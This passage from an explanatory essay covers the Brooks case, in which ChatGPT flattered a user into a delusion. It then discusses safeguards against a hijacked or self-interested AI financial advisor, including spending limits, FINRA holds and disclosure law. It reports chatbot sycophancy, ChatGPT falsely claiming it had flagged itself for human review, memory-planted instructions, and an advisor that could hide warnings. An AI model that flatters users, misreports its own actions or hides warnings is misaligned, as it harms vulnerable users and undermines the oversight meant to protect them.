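He also asked Google's Gemini twice. The first time, according to Milton, he asked a leading question, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May, troubled that no expert had answered, he opened a new chat and described the claims as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini rated the chance that they were true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, and ChatGPT finally admitted that none of it was real.

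Gemini helped Brooks because it received the whole story at once in a fresh chat, not because it was a wiser model. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Later, 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported a test in which Gemini and Grok encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down.

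After the admission, Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely claimed that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that the conversation was marked for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report itself. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

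Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. Most of the replies were generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings. Eventually a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". The savings user should also report the problem through the provider's website or by email and keep a copy, because a chatbot's statement that it has filed a report is no evidence that it has.

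Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The company calls the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

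### What recovery takes

Brooks now helps to run the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people who have had a similar experience or have a relative who did. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), members at first spent much of their time reading transcripts and learning how language models work, but the group now concentrates on talking. A member called James had spent $900 on equipment to free ChatGPT, which he believed was conscious, and recognised his situation only when he read about Brooks. He said that talking with people gave him the disagreement and slow replies he had been missing.

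Shame seems to be a large obstacle to recovery. Brooks described shame, embarrassment and suicidal thoughts after his delusion ended. Michael Lines, a Californian who is suing OpenAI over a religious delusion, took six months to bring himself to read his chat logs, according to International Business Times' *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus*. Someone in that state could ask a friend to review the logs first. Friends may not know how to help, though, and 404 Media found no handbook for talking to a person in this situation.

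Some people need medical care. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, the writer left hospital within a week, after sleep and medication, but had nightmares for some time, and computer glitches brought back the old fears. Columbia Magazine reports that researchers suspect such breakdowns mostly affect people already close to serious mental illness. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how the savings user would feel about a bad fund.

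These accounts all come from people who chose to speak, and the Human Line does not claim to replace therapy. Still, the value members place on disagreement fits the finding that collaboration weakens the continued influence of false claims. The savings user could rebuild her judgement by ringing her brother again and by deciding what she thinks before asking any advisor, starting with choices where a mistake would do little harm.

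### Safeguards to set up beforehand

A limit on what the advisor may do alone also limits what a hijacker can take. If the advisor can move at most £200 a week without approval and the user reads her bank statement every four weeks, she can lose about £800 before she could notice. The limit should apply to the weekly total, not to each transfer, and the bank should enforce it so that the advisor can't change it.

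The limit does not help if the advisor persuades her to make the transfer herself. She could ask her bank to hold any transfer above £5,000 for three days, whoever makes it, and use the time to speak to someone. There is only indirect evidence that this would help against a persuasive AI.

US brokers can already delay a suspicious transaction and call a contact the customer has named. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for US brokers, requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult it may contact about a customer's account. The customer can decline, and the contact gains no power over the money. Rule 2165 allows a firm to hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that somebody is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult who cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

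The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority or court. The firm must tell the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that person of the exploitation. This exception matters for AI too, because a suspected AI advisor that sorts the user's inbox could hide a warning sent only there.

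The rule would not cover most of the cases here. Brooks was 47, and a customer who sincerely wants a lawful but overpriced fund is probably not being exploited as the rule defines it. The rule also lets the firm choose not to act. British banks have a similar power without the age limit. They can delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

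AI providers could also use trusted contacts. Brooks's lawsuit asks that ChatGPT automatically alert a user's emergency contacts to suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs, but automatic alerts could produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of 800 million people. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would produce about 8 million false alarms, so only about one alert in 15 would be right. Each false alarm would tell a relative something private and untrue about the user. FINRA's approach avoids much of this problem because a person reviews a particular transaction before the firm alerts anyone.

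Users should also keep records where the advisor can't edit them. Brooks's export let journalists and Adler establish what ChatGPT had told him. British and EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, but the copy may not include the provider's standing instructions or the search results behind an answer.

### Who has to tell the user

No law seems to plainly require providers to tell users when their advisor has been working against them. Which rules come closest depends on the cause.

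If an advisor is hijacked, its user may have a right to be told under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to tell people about a breach of their personal data that is likely to put them at high risk. A breach can involve unlawfully altering data as well as stealing it. Planting a note among a user's saved preferences arguably alters her data, but the provider could reply that she clicked the button herself and that nobody broke its security. American state laws on data breaches are less likely to help, because they generally concern someone obtaining or accessing data.

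If the provider did the steering, telling users would mean reporting itself. A British bank has a stronger duty to do so than most, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires a firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm to put this right, with compensation where appropriate, and that would be hard to do without telling them. Regulators can also order disclosure. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the maker of Flo, a period-tracking app, to notify users that it had shared their health information.

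The rules protect users least when the fault is in the model itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California requires reports of critical safety incidents to a state office. Neither requirement includes telling the person who followed the advice.

Providers mostly inform the public at large. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o rollback in posts on its website. Brooks began his conversation about pi a week later and had not heard of the problem. When OpenAI published its estimates of users in mental distress in October 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) noted that the company did not commit to updating them regularly and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Users learn nothing about their own conversations from such figures.

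Providers could often identify the people affected. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. According to Milton, 86% showed unwavering agreement and 91% flattered him as unique. Adler told Fortune that the company had classifiers that could detect this but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. A provider that finds the same promotional instruction in thousands of memories can likewise identify the users who need to know.

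A useful notice would name the subject affected, give the dates and attach the relevant answers. The provider should send it quickly, because corrections work better when they come soon and from the original source. It should not appear in the advisor's own chat, where users can't tell a real notice from an invented one like those Brooks received. If it goes out by email, scammers would soon send imitations asking people to click a link to secure their assistant, so a genuine notice should contain no links and ask users to open their account settings themselves.
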